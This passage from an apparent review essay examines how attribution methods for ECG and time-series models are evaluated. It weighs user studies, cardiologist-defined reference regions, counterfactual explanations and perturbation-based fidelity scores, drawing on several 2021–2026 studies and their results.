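None of these reviews gives a separate count for time series. The closest evidence is a statement in *Beyond Local Inspection* (July 2026), a comparison of attribution methods for ECG models, that evaluation with users is "largely absent from ECG and time-series XAI" (explainable AI). The paper cites three reviews in support but gives no percentage. It adds that researchers in these areas mostly rely on technical measures or look at examples, and seldom collect clinicians' judgements in a structured way. It argues for changing this because clinicians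 will not adopt a method they do not find useful, however well it scores.

### Saluja and colleagues' objection to score-only work

In *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Explainability for Multivariate Time Series*, Saluja, Malhi and colleagues (2021) tested explanations of a company's sales forecasts on 60 people. They first reviewed earlier work, in which some researchers had applied SHAP to financial data or to nitrogen dioxide levels in Madrid without evaluating the explanations. Schlegel and colleagues, in one of the founding papers on scores for time series, had evaluated theirs with perturbation tests, but Saluja and colleagues objected that this method was itself unverified and involved no people. In their view, the primary criterion for any explanation is whether it improves people's understanding of how the model decides. They also counted increased trust in the model as a good sign.

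They were right that the tests needed checking, but doing so does not necessarily require people. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, later checked AMEE against artificial signals.

A fidelity test does not need to involve people, but leaving them out limits what one can conclude from the results. Schlegel and colleagues could show that SHAP worked on all their models, but not that its attributions helped anyone understand the models.

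Trust is a poor criterion in any case, because the false heatmap in the invented ambulance example would make a cardiologist trust a bad model more.

### Three layers of evidence

In June 2026, Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026), in *From signal to bedside*, made a similar criticism of research on ECGs, but kept fidelity and usefulness apart. They were responding to a study in which Arends and colleagues had compared twelve attribution methods on more than 1.5 million heatmaps and found their reliability limited. Bhardwaj and colleagues accepted that result. They objected that the study left open what the heatmaps do to clinical decisions, and asked for three layers of evidence:

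- **Predictor performance:** whether the model makes correct predictions.
- **Explanation fidelity:** whether the heatmap shows what drove those predictions.
- **Effect on clinical decisions:** whether doctors who see the heatmap make better decisions.

An accurate model can have misleading heatmaps, and doctors can misread or ignore a faithful one. Suppose cardiologists review 200 ECGs, and the model is wrong about 20 of them. Without heatmaps, they correct 10 of the errors. With heatmaps, they might correct 14, because some highlights fall on obvious noise, or only 6, because convincing highlights make the wrong predictions seem well founded. The perturbation score would be the same in both cases, since it depends only on the model, the recordings and the attributions.

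To tell such cases apart, Bhardwaj and colleagues propose randomised reader studies in which one group of clinicians sees only the model's predictions and another also sees explanations. Researchers would compare the groups' diagnostic accuracy, how often they override the model's errors, and whether their confidence matches their accuracy. Trials within the normal workflow could then show whether heatmaps change decisions such as admitting a patient. Bhardwaj and colleagues also want reporting standards for clinical AI to distinguish explanations that have passed technical tests from those tested for their effect on decisions.

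The letter contains no new data, and it has no separate layer for understanding. If heatmaps made no difference in a reader study, researchers would not know whether the doctors had misunderstood them or had understood them but found nothing useful. Forward simulation could help separate these explanations, because it tests whether the doctors can predict the model's output.

### Validating a score against people once

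Researchers who call for human judgement differ in how much of it they want. The most modest demand is to check a score against people before relying on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim held a version of this view, recommending scores for kinds of explanation that human experiments had already validated. Baer and colleagues also call for researchers to validate scores against human outcomes, but do not reject scores as such.

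Researchers can validate a computational score by showing groups of people attributions with different scores and measuring how well each group understands the model. If understanding rises with the score, later researchers can use the score instead of asking people. If understanding rises only up to a certain score, they can ignore differences above that point.

Cost is a weak objection to this demand. Baer and colleagues recruited 200 people for a controlled experiment of this kind in 2026, and a dependable result would be useful for evaluating many later methods.

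A single validation, however, may not cover much. Baer and colleagues defined accuracy as the overlap between the highlight and a known region, because they could not set a perturbation score to an exact level. It is still unknown whether their results also hold for perturbation scores. Laypeople reading one artificial signal may also differ from cardiologists reading twelve leads. The validation would therefore have to be repeated for each combination of score, kind of signal and kind of reader, which is still far less work than testing every method.

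### A user study for each new method

Suh and colleagues go further and call human testing the "gold standard" for any claim of explainability. They want reviewers to challenge papers that claim a method is explainable with little or no evidence. They make an exception for work that uses explanations for scientific discovery, since experts can check the discoveries directly. Pičulin and colleagues also consider user studies essential and want the field to rely less on scores, but they care at least as much about improving the studies, most of which they consider weak.

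Suh and colleagues compare an untested explanation to a drug that a company sells without clinical trials because it believes in the biology. The comparison is a good argument for testing explanations before doctors use them, but a weaker one for a user study in every paper, because drug companies screen many compounds cheaply and take only a few to trials.

They also answer the objection that participants are biased or unrepresentative. The standard datasets for measuring a model's accuracy have the same flaws, they say, and everyone uses those anyway. This is a fair reply about bias, but it doesn't address cost. Researchers can reuse a dataset for years at almost no expense, whereas each new method would need new participants.

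Testing every new method with people would require many participants. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 77% of 617 papers proposed a new method, which is about 475 papers in two years at three conferences. With 30 people seeing the new explanations and 30 in a comparison group, these papers would have needed 28,500 participants. Still, Saluja and colleagues managed to recruit 60 people for one paper from a university environment. Experts are much harder to recruit, and Suh and colleagues found several papers with only two or three.

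Researchers have suggested several ways of reducing the burden:

- **Test later.** *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) observes that user studies usually come at a late prototype stage because they are expensive. Waiting has another advantage, since Nauta and colleagues cite a warning that early user studies can kill promising ideas.
- **Reuse the design.** A 2025 seminar, which Stumpf, Teso and Daly summarised, worked on experimental designs that other researchers could use again. This saves planning time, though not the participants' time.
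- **Test only the part that people see.** Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, propose validating the technical components of an explanation separately from its presentation, and consider user studies invaluable for the presentation. On this view, a faster way of computing the same SHAP values would need no new participants, but a new way of drawing them would. A new attribution method is harder to place, because it may produce more scattered heatmaps even if the colours and layout stay the same.
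- **Replace the participants.** *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024) also calls user studies the gold standard in healthcare, but warns that repeating them in other institutions can be prohibitively expensive, and looks to language models for an alternative. A language model's answers would be another computational score, however, and researchers would first have to check them against people.

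### User performance as the final criterion

The most demanding view is that an explanation is good if people perform better with it. Saluja and colleagues come close to this view by making improved understanding the primary criterion. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) proposes judging explanation methods by how well users complete a task that the explanation should help with. This tests both links at once. The blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* supports this approach by treating explanations as a means to an end and criticising researchers who design them with little thought for their use.

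Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system is a serious problem for this view, because its highlights improve users' decisions without describing how the text classifier works. If users' performance is the only criterion, these highlights are an excellent explanation. They do benefit users, but only by helping them decide when to trust the classifier, and they would be useless to an engineer trying to repair it.

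Other advocates of testing with users avoid the problem by treating fidelity as a separate requirement. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to complement existing measures with tests of whether explanations help with specific tasks, such as debugging or decision-making, but they still consider fidelity necessary in most cases. Bhardwaj and colleagues also give fidelity its own layer. *Beyond Local Inspection* calls domain experts the ultimate judges of an explanation's utility, which leaves fidelity to other tests.

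The demand on time and resources is most serious here, because a convincing test needs the intended users and a task close to their real work. Saluja and colleagues chose laypeople and a simplified task because they lacked the time and resources for a study with experts. Such a test would be out of proportion for most papers that propose an attribution method. It is more reasonable for a hospital that plans to show heatmaps to its doctors, because the hospital would be testing only one system and the result would bear directly on patients.

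A reader study can also make good use of scarce experts. Ten cardiologists who each read 100 ECGs provide 1,000 decisions, although these provide less information than decisions by 1,000 different cardiologists, because each reader has their own habits. The hospital could add a group that sees the model's prediction and its confidence but no heatmap. If that group corrected as many errors as the group with the heatmap, the heatmap would not have helped the doctors catch more of the model's mistakes.

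## The case for expert reference standards or other kinds of explanation

Cardiologists already have guidelines on where to look on an ECG. They check the ST segment for ischaemia, a shortage of blood in the heart muscle. For atrioventricular block, a delay between the upper and lower chambers, they check the PR interval, which runs from the start of the P-wave to the start of the QRS complex. Some researchers want to score attributions against a fixed standard based on this knowledge, so that doctors don't have to judge each new method. Others think heatmaps over single time points are the wrong kind of explanation, even if they score well and doctors like them.

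### Reference regions from clinical guidelines

*Beyond Local Inspection* shows how to build an expert reference standard. For this July 2026 study, two board-certified cardiologists marked the PR interval, the ST segment and the QRS complex on a standard heartbeat of 500 time steps. The QRS complex is the reference region for two conditions, right and left bundle branch block, in which the electrical signal reaches one side of the heart late.

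The researchers trained a convolutional network for each of the four conditions on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs. They applied 13 gradient-based attribution methods to recordings in which the network had correctly detected the condition, and took two heartbeats from each. A method's coverage is the percentage of its positive attribution that falls inside the reference region, added up over all the heartbeats and all twelve leads. A wide region collects a good deal of attribution by chance, so the researchers rescaled each method's coverage $C$ using the coverage of a random heatmap:

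$$\text{normalised coverage} = 100 \times \frac{C - C_{\text{random}}}{100 - C_{\text{random}}}$$

A random heatmap scores 0 on this scale, a perfect one scores 100, and a method that avoids the region gets a negative score. For ischaemia, random coverage was 38.1%. A method with 63.8% coverage therefore scores 41.5, and one with 4.6% scores −54.

Each method's final mark is its lowest normalised coverage across the four conditions. A hospital chooses one method and applies it to whatever condition a patient has, so a good average could hide a serious failure. The table gives the results for seven of the methods, in per cent.

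| Method | PR interval (atrioventricular block) | ST segment (ischaemia) | QRS (right bundle branch block) | QRS (left bundle branch block) | Lowest normalised coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε with SIGN | 71.4 | 63.8 | 87.0 | 75.3 | 41.5 |
| Gradient × SIGN | 65.5 | 52.2 | 73.1 | 66.3 | 22.8 |
| Gradient × Input | 56.9 | 47.7 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 15.5 |
| Random heatmap | 34.0 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 31.9 | 0.0 |
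| Gradient | 64.0 | 32.8 | 68.1 | 69.6 | −8.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 28.1 | 29.0 | 96.2 | 80.6 | −14.6 |
| DeepSHAP | 58.3 | 14.7 | 91.1 | 93.6 | −37.7 |
| LRP-ε | 50.4 | 4.6 | 97.0 | 93.9 | −54.0 |

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the network's output back through its layers according to fixed rules. Its standard version ranked last and its SIGN version ranked first. The standard version assigned almost no relevance to the ST segment because its attributions largely followed the height of the signal. Gradient × Input has a similar bias towards the tall QRS spike, since it multiplies each gradient by the voltage at that point. The SIGN versions keep only the plus or minus sign of the voltage.

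Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance on at least one condition. A researcher who had tested only the bundle branch blocks would have ranked standard LRP among the best, because the reference region for those conditions happens to contain the spike. The written standard exposed this failure. It took two cardiologists' time to produce, and other researchers can reuse it for any number of methods. The result also doesn't depend much on exactly where the cardiologists drew the edges of the regions. Moving the edges by 10 time steps left the broad ranking unchanged. Widening the regions by 20 steps lifted several voltage-driven methods above chance, but only because the ST region then included part of the spike.

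### When the model uses something else

*Beyond Local Inspection* states that coverage measures plausibility, and it includes no perturbation test. It argues that the comparison is still informative because every method explained the same network, and one network cannot account for both 63.8% and 4.6% on the ST segment. This shows that the methods disagree, but not which of them represents the network more accurately. If the ischaemia network relied mostly on the QRS complex, the method with 4.6% might be more accurate. A heatmap can also score well without any information about the model. When the researchers used the recording itself as a heatmap, its coverage for right bundle branch block was 60.7%, nearly twice the random figure.

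Menadjiev and colleagues found an example in which scoring against a reference region penalises a more complete account of the model. Their network detects left-ventricular hypertrophy from an ECG and the patient's age and sex, and the expected region was the QRS complex. The QRS complex ranked first in 23 of 40 cases when the attribution covered only the signal, but in only 13 when age and sex could also receive attribution. Age then ranked first in 25. The fidelity score hardly changed, from 0.598 to 0.597.

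A separate check supports the high ranking of age. Replacing only a patient's age with the median shifted the prediction by an average of 1.149 in log-odds, enough to roughly triple the odds. The attribution to age averaged 1.265 on the same scale. The network therefore did rely on age, and the explanation that revealed this matched the expected region less often. This reliance is not necessarily a fault, since the voltage criteria for hypertrophy depend on age.

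A reference region can also cover too little of the signal. A standard that includes only the ST segment would lower the scores of the wider heatmaps in *TRACE*, even if the model uses the whole heartbeat.

Reference regions also vary in quality. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (November 2026) scores heatmaps for ECG models against a region that only approximates the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T-wave. The paper warns against treating these scores as clinically verified. It tests fidelity separately, by altering the highlighted parts of the ECG and measuring the change in the model's risk score.

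Coverage cannot be interpreted without a separate fidelity test, because low coverage could mean either that the model ignores the region or that the attribution method fails to show that the model uses it. If the method has passed a fidelity test, the first explanation is more likely. The guideline can then be used to audit the model, which is a better use for it than grading the heatmap.

However, much of what experts know is not about location. *Beyond Local Inspection* uses the same reference region for right and left bundle branch block, although cardiologists tell them apart by the shape of the QRS complex and the leads in which that shape appears. A heatmap could cover the region perfectly and still not show which shape the model had recognised.

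### Counterfactuals for non-experts

Because of problems like these, Schlegel and Keim propose first showing users a counterfactual next to the original signal, as an overview, rather than a heatmap. Users who want more detail could then open the attributions, and finally change individual time points to see how the model responds. Schlegel and Keim would reserve attributions for domain experts and give non-experts counterfactuals instead. *Signal or noise?* (Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues, 2026), the study of twelve ECG attribution methods that Bhardwaj and colleagues answered, also suggests that counterfactuals or inherently interpretable models might serve clinicians better.

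A heatmap over the ST segment does not show whether the model responded to the segment's height or its slope. A counterfactual might show that the model classifies the same trace as normal when the segment is 0.1 millivolts lower. A cardiologist can then see what kind of change affects the classification and how large it has to be.

Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, describe the search for a counterfactual as a trade-off between two aims:

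$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x'} \; \big[\lambda\, L(f(x'), y') + d(x, x')\big]$$

The first term penalises an altered signal $x'$ that the model $f$ does not assign to the desired class $y'$. The second is the distance between $x'$ and the original $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Anyone with access to the model can easily check the result by running $x'$ through it and seeing whether the prediction changes. No such direct check exists for a heatmap. But a counterfactual shows only one change that would alter the prediction, and there may be many others.

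It can also be unrealistic, because the values in a signal depend on their neighbours and a change at one moment may produce an abrupt peak that no heart could generate. Schlegel and Seidl survey methods that address this, for instance by borrowing stretches from real recordings or training a generative model. Their survey still lists better user-centred design as future work, five years after Schlegel and Keim's proposal.

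The proposal rested on research into human reasoning and on one user study, *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020). The researchers recruited 455 people online for four experiments, on images, text, audio and ECGs. In the ECG experiment, participants saw a heartbeat, the model's classification and two explanations, and chose the better explanation. One type of explanation was a set of similar heartbeats from the training data, which the researchers selected by comparing activity in the network's last convolutional layer. Participants chose these examples 84.8% of the time when they were available. They chose heatmaps less often, at 42.0% for Grad-CAM++ (a refinement of Grad-CAM), 40.4% for gradients and 32.8% for SHAP.

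This result shows that laypeople prefer examples to heatmaps for time series. Schlegel and Keim take it as a clear demonstration that examples are better suited to such data, but the participants did not have to predict anything, and Jeyakumar and colleagues caution that the results do not make any method inherently superior. Jeyakumar and colleagues also had to supply the true label in a question meant to check attention, because they doubted that the average participant could make sense of an ECG. They noticed, too, that heatmaps sometimes highlighted flat stretches instead of the spikes, which may have made participants dislike the heatmaps even where the model did use those stretches.

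The experiment also did not include any counterfactuals. The examples people liked were real, unaltered heartbeats resembling the one in question. The study gives some reason to show non-experts examples, but it cannot justify choosing counterfactuals.

### Attribution to named parts of a heartbeat

GRAIL, the October 2026 method behind the result about age, keeps attributions but changes their units. It divides a heartbeat into the P-wave, QRS complex, T-wave and the background between them, and describes each part with a few named features, such as its level, its trend and the height of its peak. GRAIL measures a feature's contribution by comparing the model's output with and without it. When it removes a feature, it generates a plausible replacement that joins smoothly onto the neighbouring signal, rather than filling the gap with a flat line or noise. It then divides up the prediction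 using Owen values, a version of the Shapley value for features that belong to groups, so the contributions of the QRS features add up to the contribution of the QRS complex.

For one premature heartbeat that started in the ventricles, the QRS complex contributed +5.70 in log-odds, of which +4.16 came from its unusually high level. A cardiologist can compare this with what they know about such heartbeats, but could hardly do the same with a score for sample 137.

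Menadjiev and colleagues tested fidelity by removing parts of the signal and correlating the effect on the model with the attributions. When they replaced the removed parts with realistic generated signal, GRAIL scored 0.83 on their main ECG data and the best competing method scored 0.66. With a simpler kind of replacement, GRAIL scored 0.37 and the best competing method scored 0.52. GRAIL's lead therefore depends on the kind of replacement, and it is largest when the test uses the same kind as GRAIL itself.

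The method also needs someone to supply the parts. When GRAIL had to find its own regions instead of using boundaries that cardiologists had marked, its ECG score fell from 0.83 to 0.50. Hearts have agreed anatomical landmarks, but the two industrial datasets in the study had no such annotations, and neither does a shop's sales record. It is not yet known whether experts find the named parts useful. Menadjiev and colleagues call this the most important question and plan a user study next.

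### Counterfactual ECGs and their ratings

In *UniCoMTE*, Li, Sencan and colleagues (2025) showed counterfactuals to doctors. Their method starts with an abnormal ECG and looks for a similar one that the model correctly classifies as normal. It then copies segments of individual leads from the normal ECG into the abnormal one, searching for the smallest set of replacements that changes the prediction. Across 149 ECGs, it needed to replace 2.93 segments on average.

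Li, Sencan and colleagues compare this with the thousands of values in a SHAP attribution and conclude that their explanations are easier to understand. They base this conclusion on the number of items in each explanation. Three segments are less to look at than thousands of numbers, but doctors who see a heatmap don't read the numbers one by one. The clinicians in the study never rated a SHAP or LIME explanation, so their ratings can't show which kind is clearer.

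The seven clinicians saw each original ECG with the counterfactual drawn in red and rated how much it made the diagnostic criteria more apparent, from 1 (misleading) to 5 (very helpful). The mean rating was 3.69. Ratings were highest for right bundle branch block (4.04) and lowest for sinus bradycardia, an abnormally slow heartbeat (3.11). One of the clinicians thanked in the paper for completing the questionnaire is also a co-author, which makes the favourable average a little less convincing.

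For four ECGs, more than half of the ratings were on the misleading side of the scale. One counterfactual contained flat or distorted stretches, probably copied from a recording with a detached lead. Another removed the signs of left bundle branch block but introduced an atrioventricular block. The other two were meant to turn a slow heartbeat into a normal one, but the rate stayed at about 50 beats a minute.

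Li, Sencan and colleagues trace failures of this kind to inconsistent labels in the training data and to differences between clinicians' criteria. But if the model classified those two altered ECGs as normal, it was not relying on heart rate as a doctor would. The counterfactuals would then be accurate evidence of a defect in the model, and the clinicians would have rated them lower because they showed that defect. The questions were about diagnostic criteria, so the ratings measured whether the explanations agreed with medical knowledge. Changing the kind of explanation had not removed the conflict between fidelity and plausibility.

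### Predicting a model from examples

Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues (2024), in *XAI for Time Series Classification*, tested understanding instead of preference. They randomly assigned 65 volunteers, who were informatics students and researchers, to three groups. The first group saw six prototypes, three real series for each class. The second also saw a counterfactual for each prototype. The third could also drag individual time points up or down and watch the model's classification and confidence change. Everyone then took a forward simulation test on ten new series from each dataset, without access to the explanations.

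Each series covered 24 hours of power demand in Italian households (winter or summer), pedestrian traffic on a Melbourne street corner (weekday or weekend), or demand at a car-charging station (weekday or weekend). The table shows the percentage of correct predictions and its spread.

| Participants saw | Power demand | Pedestrians | Car charging | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | 65.9 ± 10 | 79.4 ± 13 | 65.3 ± 14 | 70.2 ± 14 |
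| Prototypes and counterfactuals | 61.9 ± 17 | 81.3 ± 13 | 54.4 ± 21 | 65.9 ± 20 |
| Prototypes, counterfactuals and interaction | 60.2 ± 16 | 76.2 ± 22 | 55.7 ± 13 | 64.0 ± 20 |

People who received more information did slightly worse. Håvardstun and colleagues offer three possible reasons. First, non-experts may not be able to use counterfactuals and interaction meaningfully. Second, they may form a rough rule from the prototypes that works for, say, 80% of cases, then find exceptions while experimenting and abandon it without finding a better one. The rule participants mentioned most often for the pedestrian data was a rough one, that a sharp dip at the start means one class and anything else means the other. The third possible reason is lack of effort. All three groups spent about 16 minutes, although the interactive group had much more to explore. Within that group, however, people who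 spent longer did not clearly do better.

A fourth possibility is that the prototype group's 4.0-point lead over the counterfactual group on the power data was due to chance. If the ± figures are standard deviations between participants, the standard error of that difference is about 4.9 points with groups of 17 and 16, so a gap this large could easily arise by chance. On the pedestrian data, the counterfactual group was ahead.

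Most of the overall gap between these two groups comes from the car-charging data. Without this dataset, the groups are only about one point apart. The model was right only 57% of the time on this data, although always answering with the more common class would have been right for 269 of the 365 days. A model this inaccurate may follow no pattern that a person could learn from a few examples.

At least with this little practice, counterfactuals are unlikely to greatly benefit non-experts, the people for whom Schlegel and Keim recommend them. The experiment does not show that counterfactuals confuse people, however. No group saw a heatmap, so the experiment did not test whether either kind of example is better than one.

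The choice of test may also have favoured prototypes. A counterfactual shows where the boundary between two classes lies, which helps most with series close to that boundary. Håvardstun and colleagues drew their test series at random from real data, and many of these may have been typical enough to recognise from a prototype alone. Counterfactuals might do better for an engineer who needs to know when a model's classification will change.

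## Whether computational scores measure fidelity

Perturbation scores rest on the assumption that if replacing a stretch of signal changes the model's output, the model was relying on that stretch. This holds only if the replacement removes information and does nothing else, which is hard to achieve with signals. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that scores contradict each other and change with details unrelated to the attribution.

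### What the replacement adds

Suppose a heatmap marks the QRS complex of an ECG as decisive, and a researcher tests it by setting those samples to zero. This leaves a flat gap between the P-wave and the T-wave, unlike a real heartbeat. If the model's probability falls from 0.90 to 0.40, the model may rely on the QRS complex, or it may respond erratically to a signal unlike its training data. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls this a critical flaw in perturbation methods, because a classifier's outputs for such signals are unreliable. Using the signal's average instead of zero doesn't solve the problem, since a flat stretch in the middle of a steep slope creates an abrupt step at each end.

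The replacement can also look like evidence for one of the classes. For example, a classifier might label a heartbeat recording "normal" unless it detects an extra spike. Flattening the spike in an abnormal recording changes the label, so the test works. But flattening any part of a normal recording doesn't add a spike, so the label stays the same and even a perfect attribution would score close to zero.

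*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, notes that perturbation results are also sensitive to the size of the altered pieces, the replacement values, and whether the researcher tracks the predicted class or the true one. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares two scores for time series that differ in which points they replace and with what values. InterpretTime, the framework of Turbé and colleagues, ignores points with a negative attribution and draws replacements from a chosen distribution. AUC Difference ranks points by the absolute size of their attribution and takes replacements from a series of the opposite class. AUC Difference therefore replaces a point that counted strongly against the prediction early on, while InterpretTime never replaces it.

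### Scores that depend on the class

In *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, Baer, Grau and colleagues tested whether the same attribution method scores equally well for every class. They trained ResNet and InceptionTime networks on four public datasets (FordA, FordB, Wafer and ElectricDevices) and computed attributions with five methods for up to 300 test series per class. They tried six ways of replacing values in the series, including with zeros and random noise, as well as constants from −2 to 2.

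In one run they replaced the highest-ranked points first, and in another the lowest-ranked, up to half of the series. Their degradation score, which runs from −1 to 1, is the average gap between the two probability curves. A score of 0 means the order made no difference, and a negative score means replacing the lowest-ranked points first did more damage.

Baer, Grau and colleagues then subtracted a penalty for differences between classes:

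$$DS_c = \overline{DS} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\overline{DS}_1 - \overline{DS}_0\right|$$

Here $\overline{DS}$ is the average over all series, and $\overline{DS}_0$ and $\overline{DS}_1$ are the averages for the two classes. If both classes have the same number of series, $DS_c$ is the average for the lower-scoring class, and the other class's average can be calculated from $DS_c$ and $\overline{DS}$. The table gives these values for InceptionTime and Feature Occlusion, which replaces parts of the signal, in this case with zeros, and measures the effect.

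| Dataset | Average score | Lower-scoring class | Higher-scoring class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FordA | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| FordB | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Wafer | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.54 |

Nearly all of each average comes from one class, so the average depends on how common each class is. In Wafer's full test set, 89% of the series belong to one class. Without equal sampling, the same attributions would average about 0.48 if this class were the higher-scoring one and about 0.07 if it were the lower-scoring one.

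The choice of replacement values can even reverse the result of an evaluation. On Wafer, the same Feature Occlusion attributions for the same model scored 0.28 with zeros and −0.20 with random noise.

Baer, Grau and colleagues suspect that the networks have learned to associate certain values with certain classes. This might also explain why Schlegel and Keim, who tried 16 kinds of replacement in an earlier benchmark, changed the predicted label of at most 60% of the samples on most datasets. But the attributions could also be worse for one class, in which case the scores should differ. Researchers can't check this on real datasets, because nobody knows what a correct attribution would look like.

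### Perturbation against localisation

In a second study, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025), Baer, Grau and colleagues built signals in which they knew where the classes differed. Each series was 150 points of random noise with one added pattern: a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. Both classes had the same pattern, but in one class it was either twice as tall or twice as long. The four patterns and two kinds of difference gave eight datasets.

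They computed attributions for ResNet and InceptionTime with three methods and scored them with the degradation score and a localisation score. The localisation score is 0 for a random ranking and 1 for a ranking that puts every point of the pattern first.

The localisation score was higher for the taller or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, while the degradation score was higher for the smaller or shorter pattern in six. Across individual series, the rank correlation between the two scores was weak, ranging from −0.18 to 0.29 depending on the dataset and class.

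Localisation and perturbation scores can disagree widely about the same attribution method. For Integrated Gradients on a ResNet that separated small sine waves from tall ones, the localisation score was 0.17 for small waves and 0.26 for tall ones. The degradation score, with zeros as the replacement, was 0.78 for small waves and −0.07 for tall ones. A researcher using only the perturbation result would conclude that the method explains small waves very well and tall ones no better than chance, while one using only localisation would conclude that it does rather poorly on both and slightly better on tall waves.

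The scores also depend on the type of network. Averaged over attribution methods and replacements, ResNet's degradation scores favoured the smaller or shorter pattern in all six datasets with pulses, waves or trends, while InceptionTime's did so in only two. The scores therefore contradict each other largely for ResNet, which is consistent with the suspicion that perturbation scores partly reflect the behaviour of a particular network.

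Baer and colleagues found class differences in both scores and take this as a sign that attributions actually differ in quality between classes. However, they acknowledge that a network may need only the edges of a raised level. Turbé and colleagues' doubt about localisation on artificial signals therefore applies here too.

Other scores also disagree. Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Get Me Wrong*, evaluated nine attribution methods for time series with six measures, including perturbation, weight randomisation, localisation and robustness to noise. They found that the measures were independent of each other and that no method was best on all of them. The journal version, Löffler, Lai and colleagues (2025), used five measures and again found no method that was consistently best. Some of this independence is harmless, because robustness and fidelity are different properties.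 But fidelity itself has several definitions that are not equivalent, as Sarpong and Commey point out. One requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the prediction and its reference value. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement by construction, so passing such a test is not evidence that it has divided the credit correctly.

### Twelve methods on 90 ECG models

In a March 2026 study, Arends and colleagues ran four experiments on ECG heatmaps. They reduced each of 873,710 recordings, from 192,257 patients of the University Medical Center Utrecht, to a single representative heartbeat. Almost all of the recordings were training data, and the test set contained 1,351 recordings from 250 patients. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained the same convolutional network ten times from different random starting weights, which gave 90 models. The average area under the receiver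 operating characteristic curve (AUROC) was above 0.95 for every diagnosis, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then applied 12 attribution methods and produced more than 1.5 million heatmaps.

#### Agreement between methods

For each recording, Arends and colleagues correlated the heatmaps that different methods produced for the same model. Methods with similar mathematics sometimes agreed, with a correlation of 0.96 between GradientSHAP and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients. Correlations between families of methods were uniformly low. The methods measure different quantities, so low agreement doesn't prove that any particular method is wrong, but a cardiologist who sees only a coloured ECG is unlikely to know which quantity the colour represents.

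#### Agreement between retrained models

Arends and colleagues also compared heatmaps from the same method across the ten models for each diagnosis. The average correlation was lowest for Guided Grad-CAM (0.29) and highest for SmoothGrad (0.82), which averages the gradient heatmaps of many noisy copies of the input. Most methods fell between 0.41 and 0.65. Even for sinus rhythm, the normal heart rhythm, which is simple to classify, the average over all methods was only 0.57.

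This counts as a failure of the methods only if two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in their survey of fidelity tests. Networks with different starting weights may well violate it. One could rely on the ST segment and another on the T-wave, and accurate heatmaps for the two would then differ. Arends and colleagues accept that different starting weights can lead to different but equally valid internal representations. High consistency does not prove fidelity either. The edge detector that Adebayo and colleagues ran on photographs would have a correlation of 1, because its output does not depend on the model.

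The result is a bigger problem when researchers use heatmaps for medical discovery. If a heatmap shows a possible new sign of disease that disappears when someone retrains the model, the sign probably reflects that one network rather than the disease.

#### Dependence on the weights

In the third experiment, Arends and colleagues ran the layer-by-layer randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues. For all the methods, the correlation with the original heatmaps fell within the first three steps, at the same rate as the model's accuracy. For most methods, it then approached zero. The correlations for plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation declined more slowly and did not disappear even after the researchers had randomised every layer. Part of each of these heatmaps must therefore come from the signal or the network's architecture rather than from anything the model learned.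 To save computing time, Arends and colleagues tested only one model for atrial fibrillation, so this result is less secure than the others.

#### Perturbation

Finally, they replaced the highest-ranked 30% of each input in 30 steps, using values interpolated from neighbouring points with a little random noise, which should look more natural than zeros. Replacing the points that SmoothGrad ranked highest reduced the AUROC to about 0.50. The AUROC fell to about 0.65 for DeepLiftSHAP, Gradient × Input and plain gradients, and to about 0.75 for most other methods. It was still 0.92 for Grad-CAM. The main results include no figure for replacing random points, so it is unclear how much of each drop a random ranking would also have caused.

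SmoothGrad was best in two experiments and among the three worst in another. These results can be compatible, because a heatmap may combine real information about the model with a constant component from the signal and still rank enough of the important points highly to score well on perturbation. But a hospital that used only the perturbation test would have chosen SmoothGrad without knowing that part of its heatmap does not depend on what the model learned.

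#### How far the results apply

The study used one network design and data from one hospital. Arends and colleagues chose a single, widely used design to keep differences in architecture from confounding the comparison, but the ranking may not apply to other designs. In the ECG benchmark by Turbé and colleagues, DeepLiftShap came first of six methods on a convolutional network but fifth on a recurrent one. Reducing each recording to one heartbeat also removed variation between beats, so the results may not apply to models that read the full ten seconds. Arends and colleagues also adjusted the settings of the attribution methods until further changes had no visible effect on the heatmaps, so they relied on appearance at that step.

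These limits matter more for the ranking of the twelve methods than for the finding that the choice of method and the random starting weights can change a heatmap considerably, since one well-designed example can establish this. It is harder to establish Arends and colleagues' conclusion that attribution methods are unsuitable for critical applications such as healthcare. Jacovi and Goldberg treat fidelity as a matter of degree, and consider it useful to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or group of inputs.

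### One forecast behind the average

An explanation can also be faithful enough for one series but not for another. Kechyn (2026), in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?*, trained a single network on 174,685 series of daily grocery sales, each for one item in one store. Kechyn then tested the attributions on 30 randomly drawn series, comparing the effect of masking input positions from most to least important with that of masking them in random order. A positive gap between the two means that the attribution found influential positions sooner than chance. A second test started from a neutral input and restored the positions instead.

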